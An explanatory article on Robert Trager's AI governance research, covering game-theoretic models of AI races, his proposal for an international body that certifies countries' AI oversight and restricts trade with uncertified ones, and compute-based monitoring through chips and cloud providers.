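# Robert Trager on international AI institutions and the certification of countries

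## Who is Robert Trager, and why does he think AI races are dangerous?

Robert F. Trager is a political scientist who studies how rival states might govern artificial intelligence together. He co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford and leads international governance work at the Centre for the Governance of AI. His best-known idea is a 2023 proposal, written with eleven co-authors, for an international body that would certify countries for how well they oversee AI. Before that, he and his colleagues built mathematical models of what happens when states race for a technology that could harm all of them.

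Trager came to AI late. According to IGCC's profile, *Robert Trager*, he studied at Middlebury College and the London School of Economics and worked in investment banking at Lehman Brothers before starting a doctorate at Columbia. He spent most of his academic career at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where he became professor of political science. He has also held a faculty post at Yale and an Olin Fellowship at Harvard. At Oxford, he is also a senior research fellow of the Blavatnik School of Government, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile, *Robert Trager*, describes him as a regular adviser to governments and industry.

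His earlier scholarship asked how states learn one another's intentions when each has reason to mislead. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) argued that hostile statements can be informative even though a state that would back down can make the same threats as one that would fight. A threatened state may respond by looking for new allies, building arms or striking first. That risk gives a state with little at stake a reason to keep quiet, so its rivals learn something when it speaks anyway. The same risk may keep a state that does intend to fight from saying so, which can lead to a war that an honest warning would have prevented. In his 2017 book *Diplomacy*, Trager extended the approach to other signals, such as the scope of a demand or the encouragement of a protégé.

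In the race models the uncertainty shifts from what a rival wants to what it can build, and how carefully it will build it.

### A race with a shared disaster

The central model comes from *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, who marked it as preliminary. They had in mind a broad range of state uses of AI, from cyberweapons to intelligence analysis, where hasty deployment could start an accidental war or leak a dangerous tool to criminals.

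Two players, each representing a state, compete to be the first to use a new technology successfully. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which the other can see, and after every period each has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A player at level 3 has mastered the technology, which then always works and never causes a disaster. Below level 3, a player chooses each period whether to wait or deploy. A player who deploys at level 2 can choose the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better. A player at level 1 has only the weak version and understands it poorly. The choice between a version more likely to win and one less likely to cause a disaster is the *safety-performance tradeoff*.

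The player who deploys the more powerful version shoots first. If the versions are equally powerful, a coin flip decides who goes first. A shot can win the race, cause a disaster or do neither. If it does neither, the other player shoots, provided it has also deployed. If nobody wins or causes a disaster, the game moves to the next period.

A disaster gives each player a payoff of −1. Without one, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*, where *e* is between 0 and 1. Stafford and colleagues call *e* "enmity". At *e* = 0.3, losing to the rival is three-tenths as bad as a disaster.

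In their worked example, the weaker version fizzles half the time (σ₁ = 0.5) and the powerful one 5% of the time (σ₂ = 0.05). A level-2 player using the weaker version runs a 5% risk of disaster, so with the first shot it wins with probability 1 − 0.5 − 0.05 = 45%. If it uses the powerful version instead, at an assumed 18% risk of disaster, it wins with probability 1 − 0.05 − 0.18 = 77%. A level-1 player has only the weaker version. It faces the same 18% risk because it is working at the limit of its knowledge, and it wins 32% of the time when it gets a shot.

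With *e* at 0.3 and one player starting a level ahead, the players' behaviour changes when that disaster risk, the risk of deploying at the limit of one's knowledge, is about 17%, and again at about 20%. The last column comes from solving the game with the example's values, including a 25% chance per period of moving up a level.

| Disaster risk at the limit of one's knowledge | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up | Chance the race ends in disaster |
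|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 17% | Powerful version | Deploys | Powerful version | About 18% |
| 17% to 20% | Weaker version | Waits | Powerful version | 9% to 10% |
| Above 20% | Waits | Waits | Weaker version | About 4% |

Suppose engineers start with a technology in the bottom row, with a 22% risk, and bring it down to 16%. Each deployment is now safer, but the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%, because at 22% neither player deployed while one was ahead, and at 16% both deploy at once. Even if the engineers reduce the risk to 5%, the lowest the example allows, the chance of disaster is a little over 5%, still higher than the original 4%.

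A tied player's expected payoffs explain why the behaviour jumps. If both players stick to the weaker version, each can expect a payoff of about −0.22, mostly because of the chance of losing. Using the powerful version first nearly always settles the race immediately, so the expected loss is only slightly more than the probability of disaster. Moving first is therefore worse than sticking to the weaker version when that probability is 25%, but better when it is 15%, and the rival knows this too.

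Stafford and colleagues call this *risk compensation*. Where there are several equilibria (pairs of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone), they use the least dangerous one, so their results are best cases. Safety research still helps at high enmity, when states would deploy the powerful version anyway. It can raise the risk when rivals are holding back out of caution and a modest safety improvement leads them to deploy. They suggest that researchers consider withholding incremental safety findings until these add up to a large reduction in risk, or work on making a less potent version safer so that states prefer it. Lower enmity, by contrast, never raises the minimum risk in the model.

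### The frustrated laggard

In this model, whether a race is most dangerous when the competitors are level depends on how much they fear losing and on how good the laggard's technology is.

A laggard has no reason to gamble if its version of the technology is feeble, however much it hates its rival, or if it does not much mind losing. But when enmity is high and its version, though weak, has a decent chance of working, the laggard deploys immediately, at the limit of its knowledge, because waiting probably means defeat. The leader may then take more risk too, to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and the danger falls.

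The condition depends on *e*(1 − σ₁), which is enmity times the chance that the weak version does something other than fizzle. If two tied players both wait for mastery, each has an even chance of losing, for an expected payoff of −*e*/2. Deploying the weaker version early removes a share 1 − σ₁ of that expected loss but adds a disaster risk, δ₁, so it is worthwhile only if *e*(1 − σ₁) is greater than 2δ₁. Below this threshold, nobody deploys before mastery and the risk is zero. Just above it, the laggard waits, and a tie is riskier than a gap. Above a second, higher threshold, the laggard deploys early too, and a gap becomes riskier than a tie.

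The proof needs further conditions, including a low risk for the weaker version and a pace of research that is either slow enough or fast enough, but numerical runs suggest that the pattern holds more widely. It also holds when a disaster mainly hurts the state that caused it, when no level of knowledge is fully safe, and when more than two players race. The policy implications are less clear. Other countries could in principle make such a race safer by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues mention both options but recommend neither as a general rule. They prefer institutions that reduce enmity, or pressure on both sides not to deploy.

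### Does it help to know how far along a rival is?

The players above can see each other's progress, but real programmes are often secret. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager examined how secrecy affects the danger in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). The article passed peer review at the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, which makes it the most reliable of the three race papers discussed here.

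Each state draws a research capability at random and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety lowers its performance in the race by one unit. The winner deploys its AI and avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. A parameter *m*, "decisiveness", sets how much a performance lead improves the chance of winning. At *m* = 0, the states are equally likely to win. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning, and as *m* grows without limit, that chance approaches 100%.

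Making capabilities public can reduce or increase the danger. If rivals learn that they are far apart, they relax, because the laggard has little to gain from cutting corners and the leader has little to fear. If they learn that they are close, they slash safety to get in front. Under secrecy, the danger comes mainly from weak states, which know they are weak, assume they are behind and gamble on safety. Public knowledge is safer when decisiveness is low, because the calming effect is stronger. When decisiveness is high, a small advantage decides the race, so close rivals cut safety sharply and secrecy is safer. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, the switch comes at a decisiveness of *m* = 6. States that do not know even their own capability are never more dangerous than states that know only their own.

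The article matches four historical cases to the theory. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production without showing proof, the US Air Force privately concluded that America was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The public launch of Sputnik set off a space race between close rivals, while South Africa's hidden nuclear programme provoked no comparable reaction. Most states that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These cases illustrate each combination of secrecy and distance between rivals, but they do not test the theory. The missile case also fits the model imperfectly, because its "risk" is the size of an arms build-up, while the model describes neglect of safety.

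For AI, the conclusion depends on *m*, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that *m* is low in the early, uncertain years of a field and rises as the path becomes clear, as it did for the atomic bomb between 1939 and 1942. They gave excitement about language models as a possible example of hype that makes a race look more decisive than it is. That example is less convincing now. If the route to more capable AI looks clearer to governments than it did in 2023, their argument implies that publicity about close rivals has become more dangerous.

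### Trading knowledge for restraint

If racing is bad for the racers, they should be able to strike a deal. In *The IAEA Solution*, another preliminary working paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) looked for a deal that would hold without a world government to enforce it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building bombs.

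In their model, two states accumulate ordinary AI discoveries, each useful in itself, until one that nobody could identify in advance turns out to be "transformative AI" and ends the race. Research can also cause failures that hurt both states. Under the proposed bargain, the lagging state stops its research, and the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either state cheats, the race resumes permanently.

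Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail. If the leader pays a lump sum, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Regular payments have a different problem. The laggard stands still while the leader advances, so the laggard's threat to rejoin the race weakens every year, until the leader can stop paying. The laggard expects this and plans to defect just before then. The leader expects that in turn and would stop paying even earlier, and the same reasoning applies at every earlier date, back to the first day. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to remain a threat. Stafford and Trager find that cash deals unravel when discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is probably a long way off, but that under some other assumptions only cash works.

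The size of the gap matters for a similar reason. If ordinary discoveries bring small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out or accepts a deal. If the benefits are larger, it keeps researching however far behind it is, and the two sides can reach a deal only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, a gap of two discoveries works. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and at three or more, the leader is too secure to share. Higher stakes can make the leader more willing to share. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the leader refused to share at any distance because it no longer feared a race.

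Such deals can survive even if the leader cannot see the laggard's research, or if the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries. But Stafford and Trager tested these two conditions separately, and real rivals would face both at once.

Their historical case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a ban on spreading nuclear weapons, and many countries without such weapons objected that they would get nothing in return. The superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967, and the final text, which the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968, guaranteed access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build a bomb, and nine have. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that the historian Dane Swango rejects this reading of the treaty as a bargain, and that some studies link civilian nuclear help to a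 greater chance of seeking weapons. Alliances also kept some countries from building a bomb. The treaty shows that states have demanded technology in return for restraint, but it is harder to say how much restraint the technology produced.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The most important assumption in *Safety Not Guaranteed* is that disaster is worse than defeat (*e* < 1). Stafford and colleagues call it a scope condition, and without it their players would have no reason to hold back. Governments may not share this assumption. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each side's security is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, with no term for disaster. Any side that pauses alone therefore loses, and both race past the point that would be best for everyone. That conclusion is almost built into the formula, but the formula may accurately describe how some security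 officials think.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, left the question open by treating the harm from losing control of a superintelligent AI as a variable. They assumed that racing carries a 15% risk of this catastrophe. If states rate the harm high enough, pausing serves each state's own interest, and if they rate it low, both race. Between these cases, there is one range where each would pause if it trusted the other, and another where the leader pauses and the laggard races, which looks much like the frustrated laggard. Two of the co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, but the model is not built to favour a pause.

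Roussel and colleagues disagree with Stafford and colleagues about close races, finding that near-parity is the most dangerous position. The difference probably arises because the two models offer different choices. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state chooses once whether to race or pause. In the 2022 model, tied players have a middle option, since they can use the weaker, better-understood version and hope to reach full mastery later. Whether parity between the United States and China is dangerous therefore depends partly on whether such a middle option exists for advanced AI, which neither model can establish.

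*Safety Not Guaranteed* also assumes that all the players know and agree on the risk of disaster, and the whole reversal in its worked example happens between risks of 16% and 22%. No government could estimate the risk from an untested AI system that precisely. Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for states being uncertain about each other's capability, but not about the danger. The exact thresholds therefore deserve little weight. The general mechanism, that people take more risk with things they believe to be safer, depends only on their beliefs, which could be wrong in either direction.

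Two 2026 models examine the same mechanism with companies as the players. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge grows at a steady rate. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium, but lasting joint restraint from a level start is not. Both are possible at moderate hazard, and racing is no longer an equilibrium at high hazard. Fear of disaster restrains the firms, as it does Trager's states. But faster progress in safety also favours restraint in this model, because a leader that pauses has a shorter wait for safety to catch up. Safety research could therefore encourage racing if it makes a given system less dangerous, but discourage it if it shortens a pause.

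Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found a milder form of risk compensation among three competing AI labs. When every lab's safety share rose from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs put 75% into capability research instead of 50%, but the probability of catastrophe still fell from 75% to about 54%. These percentages start from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts. Extra safety may backfire so badly in the 2022 example because the players in *Safety Not Guaranteed* jump between a few discrete versions, whereas Gan's labs adjust their speed smoothly.

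The newer work tends to favour openness over secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh found restraint harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster would stop if and only if their rivals stopped, and poor monitoring turns the race into a war of attrition. Emery-Xu and colleagues had found that openness can be harmful, but in their model the states play only once, so they can't punish a cheat in a later round. Stafford and Trager made the same point about one-shot models in 2022, arguing that information about a rival is more useful when it can help enforce an agreement.

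The remaining assumption is that the race is between two unitary states. Stafford and Trager defended it by arguing that governments can control access to their companies' discoveries, for instance through export controls. But companies set much of the pace, and six of them, rather than their governments, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. In Gan's model it does not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster. Three competing labs in the model get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months if they all follow a rule on how much computing power goes into capability research. A lab that adopts the rule alone achieves only part of the reduction in risk.

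## How would an international body certify countries instead of companies?

Trager's proposal for certifying countries builds on two papers he co-wrote in July 2023. One covers the rules a government would apply to AI companies at home, and the other covers the international bodies that states might set up.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) covered domestic regulation. Trager was one of 24 authors, though being listed does not imply agreement with every claim, according to a note in the paper. The group gave three reasons for regulating frontier AI separately: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and models spread quickly once someone steals, copies or publishes them. A government would therefore need safety standards, information about what developers are doing (through disclosure, audits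 and whistleblower protection) and a way to enforce the standards. It could impose fines after a violation or require a licence beforehand. A licence to deploy a model would resemble the approval a drug company needs before selling a medicine. The group also considered a licence to develop a model, because a thief can take one before its release and companies often use models internally first. They thought licensing might be too burdensome for the systems of 2023, and justified only for the riskiest activities.

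*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) described four possible international bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would widen access to advanced systems, and an AI Safety Project would pool researchers and computing power for safety work. The certification proposal grew out of the idea for the Governance Organization. Ho and colleagues worried that states would have little reason to join that body, and suggested in a single sentence that members might restrict AI imports from countries the body had not certified. They compared this to countries refusing flights from places that fall short of the standards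 of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency.

### Standards, audits and closed markets

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) developed that sentence into a full design in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft. Their International AI Organization (IAIO) would set minimum standards for how countries oversee civilian AI, meaning all AI except what a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence use. The standards would start with threats to public safety, where the authors expected agreement to be easiest. Countries could still differ on matters such as privacy.

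The IAIO would then audit countries. A government could fail the audit because its laws were too weak, or because it had good laws but could not enforce them. A country that could not afford its own AI inspectors could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but its own courts and ministries would still be responsible for punishing them.

Trager and colleagues sketched a licensing system as an example of what the standards might require. Developers would need a licence for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in a training run), and would have to tell the regulator beforehand about the data, hardware and training method. Companies that train models on a large scale would also need a company licence, which would depend on their security and past conduct. Data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips would need a licence too,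 and would have to account for the chips they buy, refuse service to unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

Both numbers were illustrations from 2023, and the authors expected regulators to adjust the FLOP figure. Legislators have since chosen higher thresholds. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's frontier AI law of 2025 covers models above 10²⁶. Neither law requires a licence. Any fixed threshold also misses more capable models as methods improve. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years.

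Certification would matter because of *conditional market access*, under which certified countries would ban imports of products whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell uncertified countries specialised chips and other inputs, although certification alone would not entitle a country to buy them.

Suppose a company in an uncertified country designs a tractor with the help of an AI model trained there, and ships it to a certified country. Under the import rule that Trager and colleagues propose, the certified country would turn the tractor away even if it contained no AI, because the rule covers any AI involved in developing a product. A customs officer can't tell how a tractor was designed by looking at it, so the importer would need records showing which model the designers used and where its developer trained it. Sellers of certified timber already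 keep similar records, tracing the wood through every owner. The tractor company could redesign its product with a model from a certified country, or press its own government to regulate AI and apply for certification. If the government passed the audit, the tractors could enter. Some of the pressure for AI regulation would therefore come from exporters with no AI business of their own.

### Making enforcement the default

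International punishments usually suffer from free-riding. A country that stops trading with an offender bears the cost itself, while others share the benefit, so each hopes that someone else will act. That problem remains in what *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) calls the basic version of the proposal, where each country chooses whether to restrict trade. In the strong version, a country must write the trade restrictions into its own law before the IAIO will certify it, so punishment happens automatically unless countries act to stop it. A government that goes easy on an offender also risks losing its own certificate.

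A hypothetical example shows why this could work and how it could collapse. Imagine a certified country that does 5% of its AI trade with an offender, 50% with one very large certified market and 45% with the other certified countries. If it refuses to shut out the offender, it keeps that 5% but risks the other 95%. Now suppose the large market leaves the scheme. To keep its certificate, the country would have to cut off both the large market and the offender, losing 55% of its AI trade. If it left too, it would lose only the 45% with the other certified countries. Other countries would face similar trade-offs, and each departure would make the certificate less valuable to those that remain.

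Trager and colleagues acknowledged this danger, writing that if a key market left, it could start a cascade that reduced the strong version to the basic one, if the agreement survived at all. They also expected the strong version to need more political will at the start. The strong version is optional in the full report. But in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary for a wider audience, Trager, Kreps and Harack made the import ban one of the standards and left only the export ban as a possibility. They suggested that a few major players could start the scheme and use their trade policies to draw in the rest.

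Some evidence supports tying agreements to trade. The full report cites Hoffman and colleagues, who found in *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022) that treaties with trade or financial enforcement were the most likely to achieve their aims. But governments may attach trade penalties mainly to agreements they already intend to keep.

### Aviation, shipping, finance and the nuclear alternative

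The design combines features of ICAO, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. The main alternative model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

| Body | What it examines | What a failing country risks |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO | How a country oversees its airlines, airports and air traffic | Other countries may ban its airlines |
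| IMO | Whether a country applies shipping rules | Foreign ports may detain its ships or turn them away |
| FATF | A country's laws against money laundering, and their results in practice | A place on the "grey" or "black" list |
| IAEA | Nuclear activities, to check what states have declared | Referral to the UN Security Council |
| Proposed IAIO | AI laws and the capacity to enforce them | Loss of AI trade with certified countries |

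ICAO audits countries and publishes the results, but it cannot ground an airline. National authorities act on its standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses for itself whether foreign governments meet them, and can bar a country's airlines from flying to the United States. China recognises foreign pilots' licences only if the rules behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's. ICAO also helps countries that fail to meet its standards. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train local staff. The proposal takes from FATF the idea of grading results as well as laws, using something like FATF's list of 11 outcomes.

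In 2023, several people, including the heads of OpenAI, called for an "IAEA for AI". Trager and colleagues saw three problems with that model. First, the Security Council is slow and politicised, while AI changes fast. Second, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA verifies declarations only from states without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI inspectorate would have to examine the leading powers. Third, private companies, not governments, build most advanced AI, so international inspectors would see commercial secrets. Under the IAIO, each country's regulator would deal with its companies and act as a firewall between them and international staff.

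Writers on AI governance still use these comparisons. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists ICAO and the IMO among its models for common standards and continuous oversight. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that researchers who draw on nuclear power and aviation for domestic AI rules are fairly optimistic about adapting them. *Beyond Training* (2026), however, finds that aviation, finance and medicines each offer partial lessons for AI but no complete template.

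### What the record of those bodies can show

Trager and colleagues cited two sets of figures as evidence that such regimes succeed. Civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, despite carrying far more passengers. The share of countries complying with FATF's 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022.

Flying became much safer, but the aviation figures don't show how much of the improvement came from certifying countries. Aircraft, engines, navigation and training all changed over those 75 years, and ICAO did not begin its mandatory safety audits of countries until 1999. Trager and colleagues credited a wider network of national regulators, regional bodies, airlines and airports with much of the direct effect on safety. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, later argued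 that industry consortia have also been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power, and drew eight lessons for AI from them.

FATF's figures are better evidence that outside assessment can get countries to change their laws than that those laws reduced money laundering. According to a footnote in the report, trends in money laundering are hard to measure. The IAIO would have the same difficulty, because it could count the countries with an AI regulator much more easily than the disasters those regulators had prevented.

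### Secrets, rivals and invisible imports

Trager and colleagues seem to have worried most about leaks, which they discussed at the greatest length. Some scholars believe that states used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets, and a country behind in AI might try the same with the IAIO. The national firewall deals with much of this risk, but IAIO staff still need enough information to write good standards. To set a sensible FLOP threshold, for instance, they need to know how efficient the best training methods have become. They might estimate this from a model's test scores and the compute used to train it, without seeing the method itself. For more sensitive matters, Trager and colleagues suggested copying how the IAEA handled national intelligence after the 1991 Gulf War, when it limited access to a few staff, had them sign nondisclosure agreements and punished breaches. The IAIO could also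 consider a standard that a state recommends without explaining why. They admitted that states would probably still withhold some information that the public interest required.

Rivalry between the great powers is harder to design around. The nuclear powers all wanted to stop others from getting the bomb, and every country with an airline gains from safer flying, but the leading states in AI are competing with one another for the technology. Trager and colleagues therefore doubted that the IAIO should be a UN agency. It could be an independent non-profit like ICANN, which runs the internet's domain names, or a partnership of governments, companies and charities like the vaccine alliance Gavi. Its board could reserve seats for the countries most advanced in AI, as the IAEA's board does for those most advanced in nuclear technology, and also include other states and civil society. A private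 body could start and revise its standards faster, but it would have a weaker claim to speak for the world. None of these legal forms would remove the conflict, since the scheme works only if powerful countries are willing to close their markets to one another.

The comparison with aviation is weakest at the border. Unlike an aircraft, which has to land somewhere, a model can enter a country as a file or stay abroad and answer questions over the internet. Trager and colleagues replied that export controls would have to evolve, and pointed to techniques for marking digital files and tracing their history. In the tractor example, the importing country would depend largely on what the manufacturer chose to disclose. This is a serious gap, because certification loses much of its value if countries cannot detect forbidden imports.

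Open-weight models widen the gap. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run it, and no regulator can recall the file. The report proposes regulating before and during training, and making a developer's licence depend partly on how it shares its models. These rules would bind developers in certified countries, but a capable lab elsewhere could still publish a model for the whole world. Limits on chip exports might slow such a lab down. Trager later co-wrote *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024), which proposed offering open-weight developers free evaluations and safety certification to encourage them to join the system voluntarily.

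Trager and colleagues were fairly confident that trade law would allow the bans. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let countries restrict trade to protect life, health or essential security, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily. The rules also favour measures based on international standards, which the IAIO could supply. A restriction may still have to pass a necessity test, which weighs the importance of its aim, how much it contributes to that aim, how far it restricts trade and whether a milder measure would do. They thought the bans would probably pass "as long as they are effective at mitigating risks from AI". That condition is hard to meet when importers cannot easily tell which products contain or depend on forbidden AI. A trade panel might also see standards written by a few allies as protection for those allies' companies.

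### Is there anything to certify?

The scheme depends on governments having their own rules. Trager and colleagues presumed that regulators in the leading AI countries had begun to act, and thought these countries would probably adopt some mix of liability and licensing, or a close substitute for licensing, in the coming years. The United States matters most because, according to data in the report, American developers produced 16 significant machine-learning systems in 2022, twice as many as developers in Britain, which came second.

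American practice in 2026 supports the prediction only loosely. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the outcome as licensing in practice. It is still far from the system described in *Frontier AI Regulation*, in which a developer earns a licence by meeting a known set of safety standards.

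By contrast, the White House accord of 29 September keeps the United States on a path of self-regulation, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, formally named the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It provides for controls, audits and oversight by the companies' boards, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that it leaves room for later federal legislation. Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump's ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that it lets the companies decide how much oversight they get.

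An IAIO auditor would have trouble passing such a system. The proposal requires a country to adopt the standards in statute and show that it can reliably enforce them. The accord is voluntary, and although the action against Anthropic showed that the government can stop a model, it did not show that the government would treat the next one the same way. If the IAIO refused to certify the United States, its members would have to ban products made with American AI, which few could realistically do. If it certified the United States anyway, other governments could reasonably ask why they needed laws. The proposal made consensus on minimum standards a precondition for the regime, so these events do not refute the design, but they leave the regime without its most important participant.

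Trager's work on British law points to a smaller version of country certification that needs no new organisation. Caputo and colleagues recommended that a UK frontier AI bill rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible, but keep a power to act directly in emergencies. The bill would cover foreign companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. They hoped that a well-designed law would also influence companies and governments abroad, a "London Effect". Trager was more tentative about new regulators in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a Tony Blair Institute report he co-authored, which said only that a frontier safety regulator "may eventually be needed". This version also depends on domestic law, which Britain had been slow to pass. In November 2025, Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires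 legislation* still described the government's approach as non-statutory.

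## How could anyone check that companies and countries keep to the rules?

Auditing a country's AI laws would not reveal a training run that a company had hidden from its regulator, let alone one that the government itself was hiding. Trager and his co-authors have approached both problems mainly through hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are harder to hide than data or code.

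### Why start with the chips?

The argument for governing AI through its hardware appears at length in Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Trager was one of its 19 authors, though not a primary one. They rated compute, data, algorithms and finished models on four properties:

| | Ease of detection | Ease of keeping others out | Ease of measurement | Concentration of supply |
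|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Whoever holds a chip can also disconnect an unwanted user, but anyone who downloads an algorithm can copy it for almost nothing. One company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, and it depends on machines that only ASML builds. In 2023 the world had only about 140 data centres of the size used to train GPT-4.

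Governments could use a registry of chip sales to see who has enough compute to train a frontier model. They could also steer compute towards uses they favour, such as public health research, or deny it to developers that break the rules. More speculative ideas include chips that cannot be linked into clusters above a certain size, and large training runs that need the consent of several parties. The authors disagreed about which of these would be desirable. They also noted that more visibility can worsen a race, as Emery-Xu and colleagues had found.

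Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that controlling compute has limits and risks. Some potentially dangerous models need little of it. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundredth as much as GPT-4. Researchers with $200 and a single chip stripped the safety features from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model. Countries cut off from chips have a reason to smuggle them, and eventually to build a supply chain that outsiders cannot monitor. Central control over compute could also help a government suppress dissent. Sastry and colleagues therefore wanted to exempt consumer hardware. This would exclude nearly all chips, since only about one in 400,000 of those made in 2022 was an AI data-centre chip.

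Training also keeps getting cheaper, but the authors expected the most capable models still to need the most compute, so regulators could watch the few companies able to afford it. This works for dangers that appear first in the most capable models, but it doesn't help with abilities that remain dangerous once models that have them are cheap to train, such as designing a pathogen.

Open-weight models have since made this problem more urgent. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed ones. Regulators who discover a dangerous ability in a closed model may therefore have only a few months before anyone can download a model with a similar ability. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot, so American rules on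 training runs would not be enough.

### What cloud companies can see

Many developers rent their chips. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed that compute providers should help to police them, much as banks help to police money laundering. Trager was one of the primary authors. Providers would have four roles:

- **Securing** models and data against theft, which they already have commercial reasons to do.
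- **Keeping records** of who used how much compute, so that investigators could trace a harmful model to its developer.
- **Verifying** customers' identities and checking that their declared training runs match what the hardware did.
- **Enforcing** the rules, for example by refusing compute to an unlicensed developer or stopping a run that exceeds its approved size.

Billing records already show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Network traffic and power use help distinguish training from running a finished model. But a provider cannot tell which data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

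Suppose the law requires a report on any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a customer plans one of 2.4 × 10²⁶. The customer trains the model for 30 days with each of three providers in turn. Each provider sees only 0.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is below the threshold, but also sees the customer using compute fast enough to cross it in 38 days. Heim and colleagues therefore wanted providers to measure the rate of use as well as the total.

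If the customer used all three providers at once, each would see a lower rate too, and the providers would have to compare records to spot the run. Sharing those records could expose trade secrets and raise competition-law problems. Heim and colleagues thought the danger of customers splitting runs this way was limited, because few providers have enough chips. If regulators set the threshold just above today's largest models, a customer would have to spread a next-generation model needing ten times the compute over more than ten providers.

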